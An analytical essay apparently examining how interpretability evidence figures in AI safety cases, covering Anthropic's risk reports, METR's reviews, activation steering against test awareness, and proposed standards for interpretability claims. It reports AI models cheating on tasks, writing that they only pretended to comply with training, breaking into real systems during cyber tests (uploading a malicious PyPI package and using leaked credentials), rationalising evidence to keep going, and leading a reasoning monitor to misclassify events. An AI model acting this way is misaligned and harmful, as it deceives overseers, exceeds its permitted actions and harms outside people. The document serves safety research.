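Interpretability is one of four sources of evidence for Claim 2, alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use, and outside testing. It is one of seven considerations for Claim 3. Anthropic says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the question by studying a model in isolation. It compares this to neuroscience, where researchers can't yet rule out that a person is deceiving someone.

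Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended search, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic thought the search would probably have caught coherent misaligned goals that are active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not expect the search to catch context-dependent misalignment, meaning a dangerous goal that the model takes on only in certain situations, if the researchers had not studied those situations.

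The second conclusion needs little support, because researchers cannot examine a feature that is inactive on every prompt they tried. The first is an estimate of sensitivity, which Anthropic supports only in general terms. It cites the ability of interpretability research to explain a wide range of phenomena in models, and its usefulness in earlier assessments and in exercises with model organisms. Only one of those exercises used interpretability, on a single planted objective. A reviewer would learn more from knowing how many features the researchers examined, how they chose the prompts, and what they would have counted as a sign of a hidden goal than from knowing that the work took several person-weeks.

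Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. "Likely, though not certain" is hard to falsify because a reader might take it to mean anything from 60% to 95%.

A reviewer can still put numbers on the two conclusions to see what they imply together. Suppose "likely" means that the search catches 80% of broadly active goals, and "not likely" means that it catches 10% of context-dependent ones. Suppose also that the false-alarm rate is 10% and that she starts with a 1% risk, split equally between the two kinds of goal. A clean search then lowers the total risk to about 0.61%, and context-dependent goals account for more than four fifths of what remains. If she overlooked the second conclusion and applied the 80% rate to both kinds, she would get 0.22%.

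### Would the conclusion stand without it?

Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe. For most of them, it calls its alignment findings load-bearing, along with its expectations before training, its safeguards and its findings about the model's capabilities. It doesn't say whether the interpretability part of the alignment findings is load-bearing by itself.

This evidence clearly isn't enough to rule out context-dependent misalignment. In the rest of its report, Anthropic assumes that rare forms may exist and have escaped notice. It relies instead on monitoring, security controls, and the difficulty of carrying out a complicated plan without making a visible mistake.

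It is less clear how much the case depends on interpretability for broadly active goals. Without the interpretability work, Anthropic would still have simulated scenarios, observations of real use, and arguments about training. But a model that hides its goal well would pass the simulated scenarios, and one that also waits to act on it might behave well in real use. The interpretability work therefore adds a kind of evidence that the rest of the case has little of, even if its sensitivity is unknown.

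### Steering a model away from the idea of a test

Anthropic describes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments. One of its responses uses the model's internals as a tool for running better tests. Researchers find a direction v in the activations that seems to represent the thought "this is a test", and weaken it while the model works:

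x′ = x − αv

Here x is the original activation and α sets the strength of the change. Anthropic used vectors from several sources and ran most of its key evaluations with and without these vectors.

The result of such a test is behavioural, so anyone can count how often the model misbehaves in each condition, but interpreting the counts still depends on a claim about what v represents. If a model misbehaves in 2 of 1,000 runs without steering and 3 of 1,000 with it, there are at least three explanations. The model may not have a hidden goal. It may have one but not have noticed that these were tests. Or it may have noticed, and weakening v may not have removed that knowledge because the same information was present elsewhere in its activations.

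Which explanation is right affects how much a second method adds. In an earlier example, behavioural tests and an audit of features both missed the 15 in every 100 hidden-goal models that recognised the tests, and two clean results lowered a 1% risk to 0.22%. If steering made 10 of those 15 behave as they would in real use, and both methods could then catch them as often as hidden-goal models that don't recognise the tests, two clean results would lower the risk to about 0.10%. If steering did nothing, the risk would stay at 0.22%. The results on the model under review would look the same in both cases.

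To find out which is closer to the truth, a developer could train models to misbehave except when they recognise a test, then count how many misbehave in tests when steered. As a baseline, it should repeat the count while steering in random directions at the same strength. Without these counts, a reviewer can accept that steering made the tests somewhat harder to recognise but can't say how much harder.

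Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was not preventing it from learning about important alignment problems in Opus 4.6. It based this conclusion on improvements to its tests, its use of interpretability tools, and the model's behaviour in pilot deployments. Anthropic's confidence in its behavioural evidence therefore comes partly from interpretability.

### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

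METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, graded each of the four main claims:

| Claim | Quality of the reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| 2. The assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them | Significant issues | Uncertain |
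| 4. The model has limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans | Significant issues | Agree |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its different verdicts on Claims 2 and 3 are consistent. Claim 2 is about what Anthropic found, so a reviewer can accept it after checking that Anthropic did the search and reported any bad results. Claim 3 is that the search would have found a problem if there were one. METR's main disagreement was about this sensitivity of the alignment assessment.

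METR gave two main reasons for its doubt. First, it expected models to recognise that Anthropic's generated scenarios and honeypots (staged chances to misbehave) were artificial, and it wanted an investigation of how often this happens and how it changes behaviour. Second, it listed misbehaviour that suggested the assessment might have missed more. For example, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, although the set-up and the checks for cheating differed. In 2 of 250 cases from another set of observations, the model wrote that it was only pretending to go along with its training. None of these examples shows a coherent hidden goal, but they made METR less sure that Anthropic would have caught one.

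METR thought these doubts mattered most for three of the eight routes to catastrophe: doing subtly poor safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions in major governments. These are the three for which Anthropic had called the model's lack of bad intentions a strong mitigating factor. Anthropic had also rated monitoring as weak for two of them, so there would be less to stop the model on those routes if it did have a hidden goal.

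METR mentions the interpretability investigation only when it restates Claim 2, and it doesn't discuss the steering, so its agreement with Claim 2 shouldn't be read as an endorsement of how Anthropic's researchers labelled features or chose prompts. Its uncertainty about Claim 3 isn't a rejection of those methods either. But METR did say that the evidence for Claim 3, taken together, was not convincing. That evidence included several person-weeks of interpretability work, so METR evidently didn't think the work settled the matter.

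METR's recommendations support the same conclusion. It asked for studies of evaluation awareness, fine-tuning experiments to see how well models can disguise their reasoning, wider monitoring, and a set of assessment methods that nobody uses while improving the model. It did not ask for more interpretability. Reserving some methods would also make evidence from model internals more reliable, by reducing the risk that a developer keeps adjusting a model until the usual tools find no problems.

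METR also noted that Anthropic never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals. Similarly, a reader can't tell whether the researchers would have treated a concealment feature being active as a warning sign.

METR had much better access than an ordinary reader. It saw an unredacted draft and an internal critique, and asked more than two dozen questions. In one exchange, it learned that Anthropic's experiments on subtle sabotage had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model as a result, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. In a similar exchange about the interpretability work, METR could have learned how many leads the researchers followed and dropped.

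### Reassurance from earlier models

In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how a misaligned model might do nothing suspicious for months to avoid being caught. Its good behaviour would then be weak evidence about its goals. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that models up to the level of Opus 4.6 would become misaligned in this way without earlier failures as a warning. It was "further reassured" by its limited interpretability work on recent models.

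Anthropic had used almost the same sentence in its report on Opus 4.6, referring to work on Opus 4.5 and similar models. In both documents, interpretability evidence about earlier models supports a claim about what Anthropic's training usually produces, and that claim supports a conclusion about the newest model. The evidence loses some weight at each step. Anthropic gave less weight to the comparison with earlier models for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

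Repeating the search on each new model would also add less evidence than it seems to, because every search would miss any kind of goal that the researchers' tools can't represent.

The Mythos Preview update does help show where interpretability could be most useful. Anthropic lists five possible sources of misalignment. It expects two of them to leave signs in the training environments or data, such as an exercise that rewards cheating, but the other three might not. In one of these, deceptive alignment, the model deliberately produces data that looks harmless, so monitoring the data would fail for the same reason as behavioural tests. An internal sign of the deception would be valuable evidence, but only if researchers could recognise it in a model that was trying to look harmless.

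Unlike the Opus 4.6 report, the update has no separate section on exploratory interpretability. Anthropic lists the alignment audit among its sources of evidence, alongside early internal use, monitoring of training, experience with earlier models and tests of covert abilities. Readers therefore can't easily tell how much the rating would change without the internal evidence.

### A more detailed argument in August 2026

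The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) largely kept the structure of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic reorganised the argument in August. In the new edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a model it calls Model 2, Claim 3 is that unknown severe misalignment of a pervasive kind is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it:

| Claim | Basis | Strength of the conclusion |
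|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| 3.2 | Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.3 | The particular training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.4 | The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

This is easier to review than a single list of evidence, because each line has its own strength. Claim 3.3 also supplies some of the argument about training that Feakins and her colleagues found missing from AI safety cases. Evidence from inside the finished models fits most naturally under Claim 3.4. If that claim failed, the other three would have to justify "very unlikely" without any assessment of those models.

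The four lines are not fully independent. Anthropic knows its earlier models partly through the same kind of assessment, so a blind spot in those assessments would weaken both 3.1 and 3.4.

An error in Claim 3 would also affect the final risk more than an error in the corresponding claim about context-dependent misalignment, because Anthropic is less confident that the resulting harm would be mitigated. It considers catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment "likely" to be mitigated, but harm from unknown pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%. If the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment is 2%, the chance that it exists and the safeguards fail is 0.8%. If a reviewer rejected the alignment assessment and raised the 2% to 6%, that chance would rise to 2.4%.

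Anthropic says one limitation is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Another is that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher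 risk if there were one.

These judgements are about the whole case, so nobody should quote them as findings about feature labels or steering. They do help in judging whether the conclusion would hold without internal evidence. If METR agrees mainly because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it would probably still agree without that evidence. If the models became much more capable, METR might no longer agree, and the developer would need much stronger evidence about its model's goals.

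The October review was also lighter than the March one. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto either review and to redact the October one. It made no redactions to the October review, and METR did not change any of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. A reviewer who sees only the report can assess whether its conclusions follow, but can't rerun an ablation or read the examples that the developer's researchers rejected.

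### Internal evidence after something has gone wrong

Anthropic has also used interpretability to investigate past bad behaviour. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to reach a security company's database.

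Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In a simulated version it built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, two runs would have a 96% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. The audits missed it because nobody had thought of the situation. Anthropic had acknowledged this weakness in February, when it said its interpretability work probably wouldn't catch misalignment outside the contexts it studied.

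One of the four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, shortly before Anthropic published its sabotage report on that model. Anthropic did not discover the incident until August. It considers this incident no more severe than the others, but is less certain about the causes because it has not yet studied them in the same depth. The incident supports METR's suspicion in March that some misbehaviour had gone unnoticed.

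In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately enabled internet access. They found the problem from the model's behaviour and did not need to examine its internals.

Interpretability had more to offer on the question of why the models acted as they did. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. That was what the model had written in its reasoning. Anthropic later decided that it should not have made such a strong claim about the model's beliefs from the model's own statements, and tried several other methods on the Mythos 5 transcript:

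| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then run the model again from that point | Little change in behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Show the outputs of the model's tools to other copies of it, one at a time and without the history | The copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system |
| Ask the model about its actions afterwards | Inconsistent answers, with more admission of possible harm when told that no outside observer would see them |
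| Analyse its activations | Weak signs that some statements didn't match its internal state, or were more confident than it was |

The first two results are good evidence for what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue with the task. They come from controlled changes to the input, and other researchers can examine the transcript Anthropic published. This conclusion does not depend on the activations.

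The further claim, that Mythos 5 wrote one thing while internally representing another, depends more on the interpretability analysis. It also requires several of the same steps in the argument as labeling a feature "deception". A feature for "real system" might be active because the model is considering that possibility, even if it then rejects it. Researchers would have to show that the feature tracks what the model accepts as true, and that it works the same way in a long hacking task as in the examples they used to label it. Anthropic's word "weakly" is appropriate for this evidence.

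The internal evidence mattered more for the second model in the assessment, an unreleased research model. This model had tested whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Anthropic gave it fairly mild ratings for its handling of the evidence and its concern about harm. The most worrying of its three ratings was for interpretability evidence, which weakly suggested that the model had rationalised what it saw in order to continue. Although Anthropic says the ratings are subjective, even a weak finding against a model is a reason to investigate further.

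The incidents also show why developers would like a reliable internal test. Anthropic tried new monitors that check a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. A monitor based on activations would not have to rely on that text, though it could make different mistakes.

The same problem is harder to solve with behavioural tests in newer models. In the simulated version of the PyPI incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. The test therefore can't show whether they would have acted differently if they had believed the systems were real. Researchers could look for that belief in the models' activations, but they would first have to check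 their method on models whose beliefs they already knew.

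## Proposed quantitative standards

Anthropic and METR had to argue over words such as "likely" partly because the field has no settled way to report a finding about a model's internals. Researchers have proposed several standards, each aimed at a different doubt:

| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of assumptions | A causal claim and the method behind it | A list of assumptions, with no score | Whether the claim follows from the experiment |
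| Hypothesis tests | A circuit and a set of prompts | Pass or fail on each test | Whether the circuit matches the model, omits anything or has spare parts |
| Certified bounds | A score from 0 to 1 and a rule for sampling tests | An interval for the average score | Whether the result is due to luck or to stopping at a good moment |
| Benchmarks | A method | Scores on shared tasks | Whether the method beats its rivals |
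| Compact proofs | A model and an account of how it works | A guaranteed minimum accuracy | Whether the account omits something that affects accuracy |

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Suppose the auditor copies activity along her "deception" direction from an honest run into a dishonest one, and the model then tells the truth. She concludes that the model normally lies by using this direction. This follows only if the patch didn't activate a dormant pathway, which one of Makelov and colleagues' patches did. That requirement is an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for an experiment to support a causal conclusion.

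Lin and Liu list the usual assumptions behind each method. Patching assumes that the chosen components include every route to the behaviour and that the score reflects the behaviour of interest. Claims about SAE features assume that the dictionary has recovered the model's own units rather than one of many possible sets. Lin and Liu cite evidence against that last assumption from an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

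A good score can't stand in for an assumption. The auditor would measure the same effect whether her patch worked through the model's usual route or a dormant one. To see how often researchers make this substitution, Lin and Liu asked four questions about each of ten well-known papers, including Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object circuit:

| Question | Papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give a basis for it? | None did both, 2 made an explicit claim without a basis, 8 only implied one |
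| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None had a section on them, 6 discussed them in part, 4 did not state them |
| Is there a test that could have shown the claim to be false? | None had one, 3 had a partial sensitivity analysis, 7 had neither |
| Does a score take the place of the assumptions? | Yes in 5, partly in 3, no in 2 |

Both papers in the last group were critiques of existing methods.

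One coder made these judgements. Two coders did the follow-up on 30 papers, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no paper with a section on its assumptions, which is weak evidence because an abstract wouldn't normally mention one. They also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper's authors had disclosed any assumptions. Lin and Liu's case doesn't depend much on these counts, because their main argument is that nobody can evaluate a causal claim without knowing its assumptions, and that economists already expect authors to state them.

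They want authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

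This would fit easily into a safety case, where each assumption would become a side-claim that a reviewer could challenge with a defeater. The main risk, which Lin and Liu acknowledge, is boilerplate. A developer could write "we assume that patching opens no dormant pathways" in every report and never check it. Reviewers should therefore examine the fourth item most closely, and prefer a test of the assumption to a statement of what would count against it.

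### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests. Each begins with a null hypothesis, which stands unless the data contradict it:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit outscores the full model on about half of all prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** after someone removes the circuit, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full model's scores.
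- **Minimality:** every connection matters. Removing it changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant connection would, in over 90% of comparisons. To get irrelevant connections, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit.

A circuit passes a test if the null hypothesis survives. They tried six circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
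| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, in a toy model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in a description of computer code, in a toy model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a year so that it is later than another, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

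Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the connections from GPT-2's indirect-object circuit and about 50% from its year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

The circuits still have some value despite these failures. In a looser test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with random ones of various sizes. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. A developer could fairly say that such a circuit captures much of the behaviour, but not that it is the whole mechanism.

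The three strict tests assume that a circuit is good unless there is enough evidence to reject it, which is a drawback for safety cases. Suppose the full model outscores a circuit on 75% of prompts, well outside the permitted range. The equivalence test would still pass this circuit about three times in four with only ten prompts, but almost never with 200. A developer could therefore improve its chances of passing by testing on fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests pass a flawed circuit.

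A reviewer who wants the developer to bear the burden of proof can reverse the null hypothesis, so that the circuit fails unless the data show that it falls within the permitted range. The looser comparison with random circuits already works this way.

### Bounds that survive repeated looking

An auditor who checks her results as they come in, and stops when they look good, will accept too many useless findings. In Certified Interventional Fidelity, Asiaee proposed a method that lets the auditor check as often as she likes. She first states which prompts and interventions her claim covers, and how each test will be scored from 0 to 1. For patching, the score could be the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores. The method then gives an interval for the average score over everything the claim covers.

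If she fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard formula gives the margin on either side of the average she observes:

b = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here δ is the chance of error she accepts, such as 5%. If she looks after every test, each look is another chance to be wrong, so Asiaee divides the 5% among all possible looks. The look after test n gets

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The first look gets about 61% of δ, the second 15%, the third 7%, and so on. The shares never add up to more than δ, however long she continues, so the chance that any of her intervals misses the true average is at most 5%. She finds the margin at each look by replacing δ with δₙ in the first formula.

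Suppose a researcher has run 1,000 tests and the patch has restored 97% of the behaviour on average. If she fixed the number of tests in advance, the margin is 0.043 and she can claim at least 92.7%. If she checked the results as they came in and was free to stop at any time, the margin roughly doubles to 0.095 and she can claim only 87.5%. She would then need about 2,000 tests to claim 90%, assuming the average stays at 97%.

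She can also revise the search as she goes, trying more interventions of the kinds that seem to cause failures, provided she gives each of those results less weight. For example, if she picks one kind of intervention three times as often as under her original rule, each result of that kind counts for a third as much. The weighted average still describes the population she declared at the start.

Changing the circuit itself requires a correction, because every new candidate is another chance to get lucky. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the candidates. With ten circuits, the margin after 1,000 tests grows from 0.095 to 0.101, and with 1,000 circuits it grows to 0.112. These increases are small, but the correction works only if she counts every candidate.

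These formulas assume the worst about how much the scores vary. Asiaee also describes a tighter method based on betting. A hypothetical gambler starts with one pound and bets at fair odds that the true average differs from a chosen value, such as 0.90. If the true average is 0.90, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 pounds, so if she does reach it, the auditor can rule out 0.90. She wins quickly when the scores vary little. For one version of the indirect-object circuit with 13 attention heads, Asiaee certified a recovery of at least 90% after 102 tests with the betting method, compared with 1,875 using the simpler formula.

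Asiaee tested five versions of the circuit, with 3 to 13 heads, and all recovered between 95.9% and 97.2%. A certificate of "at least 90%" is valid for all five, so a reviewer can't use it to determine which version describes the mechanism. The score also caps recovery at 100%, which hides the kind of overshoot that Miller and colleagues found on individual prompts.

The choice of interventions matters even more. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half the units from one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, then swapped activations between images to test whether the smaller network still behaved like the original. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but a developer who reports only the first has chosen the easier test. Asiaee states that the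 method estimates a quantity but does not establish whether that quantity identifies the right cause, so it works best alongside Lin and Liu's list of assumptions.

### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

A benchmark tests different methods on the same tasks, so researchers can't pick examples that favor their own method. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the usual benchmark for SAEs, scores each submitted SAE on reconstruction, label quality, probing, editing facts and several other abilities.

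Chanin found that two of the tests should not be used. One removes the features most closely tied to a class, such as a profession, and measures whether this damages that class's probe more than other classes' probes. At its standard setting, the score had no correlation with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data (−0.03). The other is the bias-removal test on which a perfect SAE scored below 11 trained ones. At some settings, both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

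The remaining tests can separate very different SAEs but often fail to separate similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 metrics could distinguish the variants better than chance, and four of those measured only reconstruction. On several others, including one-feature probing at its original setting, a different variant scored best for each seed. The metrics also ranked the similar SAEs inconsistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 on a set of very different SAEs.

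A developer whose SAE beats a close rival on one of these scores has therefore shown very little. The most reliable test was a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, so more data may fix some of these problems.

### A benchmark for circuits and variables

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) covers two other kinds of finding. It scores methods for locating circuits and methods for locating where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the digit it carries in a sum.

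For circuits, they avoid having to choose one circuit size. A method has to supply circuits containing a growing share k of the model's connections, from 0.1% upwards. For each circuit C, they calculate

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the difference in logits between two answers, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does. The main score is the area between f and 1:

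distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Suppose f rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to 10% of the connections, then stays at 1. The distance is the area of the triangle between f and 1, which is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05. A perfect score is 0.

Mueller and colleagues also report the area under f, for which higher is better. This score can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits the components that suppress a behaviour will show that behaviour more strongly than the full model does. A reviewer who wants to know how a model produces lies should ask for the distance, since the components that suppress lying are part of the explanation.

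On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a distance of 0.75, compared with about 0.02 for the best methods. On hard school science questions in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the best method's distance was 0.18. Methods have made progress, and the most progress has been on the task researchers have studied most.

A low distance doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues tested methods on a model trained to contain a known circuit, measuring how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Guessing would score about 0.5, and the best method scored 0.81. Patching connections one at a time, which had one of the lowest distances on GPT-2 small, scored 0.28, worse than random circuits. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the low score, and the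 distance and the score come from different models.

The second part of the benchmark tests whether a model stores a quantity where a researcher says it does. For example, adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 + 47 does not. If the researcher has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying that part of the activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of cases in which the answer changes as predicted.

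Methods that learn from labelled examples did best here, and SAE features did no better than the model's raw activations. The table gives the average over layers for two of the tasks on the Gemma model:

| Method | Answer to a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|
| Direction learned from labelled examples | 95% | 75% |
| Selection of raw activations | 84% | 66% |
| Selection of SAE features | 73% | 64% |

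*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later competition on the same benchmark. The best entries found circuits by combining several methods, or by dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples. In the task of locating stored quantities, one team raised the score for continents in a Llama model from 75% to 84% by allowing non-linear functions of the activations. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function could appear to find a quantity the model doesn't have, because the function would compute it itself. They want more controls before anyone treats these gains as discoveries about the model.

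### Proofs from a mechanistic account

All the standards described so far rely on samples, so they can miss rare failures. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used accounts of a model's mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs.

Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models got 99.9% of cases right on average. They use a simple mechanism in which the head's attention to a number increases by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, and the head copies whatever it attends to.

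Nobody needs this account to prove the accuracy of such a small model, because there are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, and a computer can try them all. But this approach soon becomes impossible with larger inputs, and the account offers shortcuts. Gross and colleagues showed that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated inputs built from them. They could then skip most of the cases. For still shorter proofs, they used the rule about larger numbers to group inputs together, and assumed the worst about anything the rule left unexplained:

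| Proof | Computation needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | All of it | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | About 1 part in 4 million | 95.3% |
| Also group inputs using the account of attention | About 1 part in 67 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee falls because the account of the mechanism is incomplete, and a short proof has to treat every gap in it as a possible error. Assessors can therefore use the guarantee to grade the account. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues got tighter guarantees for the models whose attention followed the simple rule more closely. A vague account would give a guarantee near zero, so this is the hardest of the standards to meet with an account that only sounds convincing.

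The main obstacle is size. These models have about 8,300 parameters, and GPT-2 small has about 15,000 times as many. Gross and colleagues also found that errors compound when they replaced several matrices with close approximations. Each error was tiny, but a proof must allow for the worst way they could combine, and the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice, and suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate any account of a mechanism and cites follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025.

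Larger proofs would still leave a problem for safety cases, because nobody knows how to write "the model does not deceive its operators" as a formula, or how to list the inputs a deployed model will receive. Both steps are easy for a claim like "the output is the largest of the four numbers."

### How a finding can meet a standard and still mislead

Some standards are too easy to meet. Korznikov and colleagues used partly frozen SAEs to show this for several of the tests in SAEBench. The confidence bounds have a similar weakness, because a meaningless score can satisfy them as easily as a useful one. The remedy is to apply the same standard to something that should fail it, such as a network with random weights, and report both results.

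A standard can also become less reliable once developers optimize for it. By Chanin's figures, rerunning the one-feature probing test on the same SAE with different seeds gives scores with a standard deviation of about 0.009. A developer who ran the test 20 times and reported the best result would gain about 0.017 on average without improving the SAE. That is more than half the 0.03 gap that Korznikov and colleagues reported between trained and partly frozen SAEs. Mueller and colleagues guard against some of this by keeping one set of test questions private. A developer could still try many methods and report whichever standard made its preferred method look best.

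The hardest problem for a safety case is that its claims are broad but the standards measure narrow tasks. Suppose the auditor has certified that her account of lying restores at least 95% of the behaviour on prompts resembling 80% of those the model will receive in use. If the account fails completely on the other 20%, the average in use could be as low as 76%, and the missing cases might include the ones that matter most. MIB's tasks involve names, sums, quiz questions and facts about cities. In the part on stored quantities, Mueller and colleagues also exclude every example the model gets wrong because they want to explain how it succeeds, whereas a safety case is mainly about how it fails.

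To judge how much evidence a pass provides, a reviewer needs to know how often correct and incorrect accounts pass. If 90% of correct accounts and 60% of incorrect ones meet a standard, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If 5% of incorrect accounts meet it instead, the ratio is 18. Researchers have begun to measure this by testing their standards on cases with known answers. Shi and colleagues used compiled programs, Chanin used artificial features, and Mueller and colleagues used a planted circuit. These cases are few and simple, and Shi and colleagues' two compiled circuits show only that correct accounts can pass.

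### Who uses them

Researchers have adopted SAEBench more widely than any of the other proposals. Chanin calls it the de facto standard, and designers of new SAEs use its scores to argue that theirs are better. MIB has a public leaderboard, though only four teams entered the 2025 competition. Lin and Liu are asking the conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add their five requirements to the checklists that authors already complete.

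None of the papers proposing these standards reports that a regulator, standards body or AI developer requires any of them. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave only general support for its estimate of what its interpretability search would catch. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes its own five-dimension framework for evaluating claims.

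## Rules for admitting and weighing the evidence

There is no agreed standard, so each reviewer has to decide how a finding about a model's internals can be used in a safety case. Researchers who have written about this since 2025 disagree mainly about whether such findings can persuade anyone outside the field, and about how reassuring it is to look inside a model and find nothing wrong.

### Persuading people outside the field

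In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence probably has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand if it is to persuade them. He imagines a tool that turns a model's internal state into honest answers. The tool reports that an action would have very bad consequences and that this is probably no accident, but people can't see how the action would cause harm, even after someone explains it. Greenblatt doubts that this would persuade decision-makers to take a costly step such as withdrawing the model, however well theory and experiments supported the tool. He also doubts that they would be persuaded by a deception probe that responds more strongly when the model gets a fake chance to escape.

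This claim is about persuasion, and a finding that wouldn't persuade a government to act can still be true. Greenblatt notes that a company's own staff could act on such a finding, for example by tightening safeguards, and that it could trigger a commitment the company had already made.

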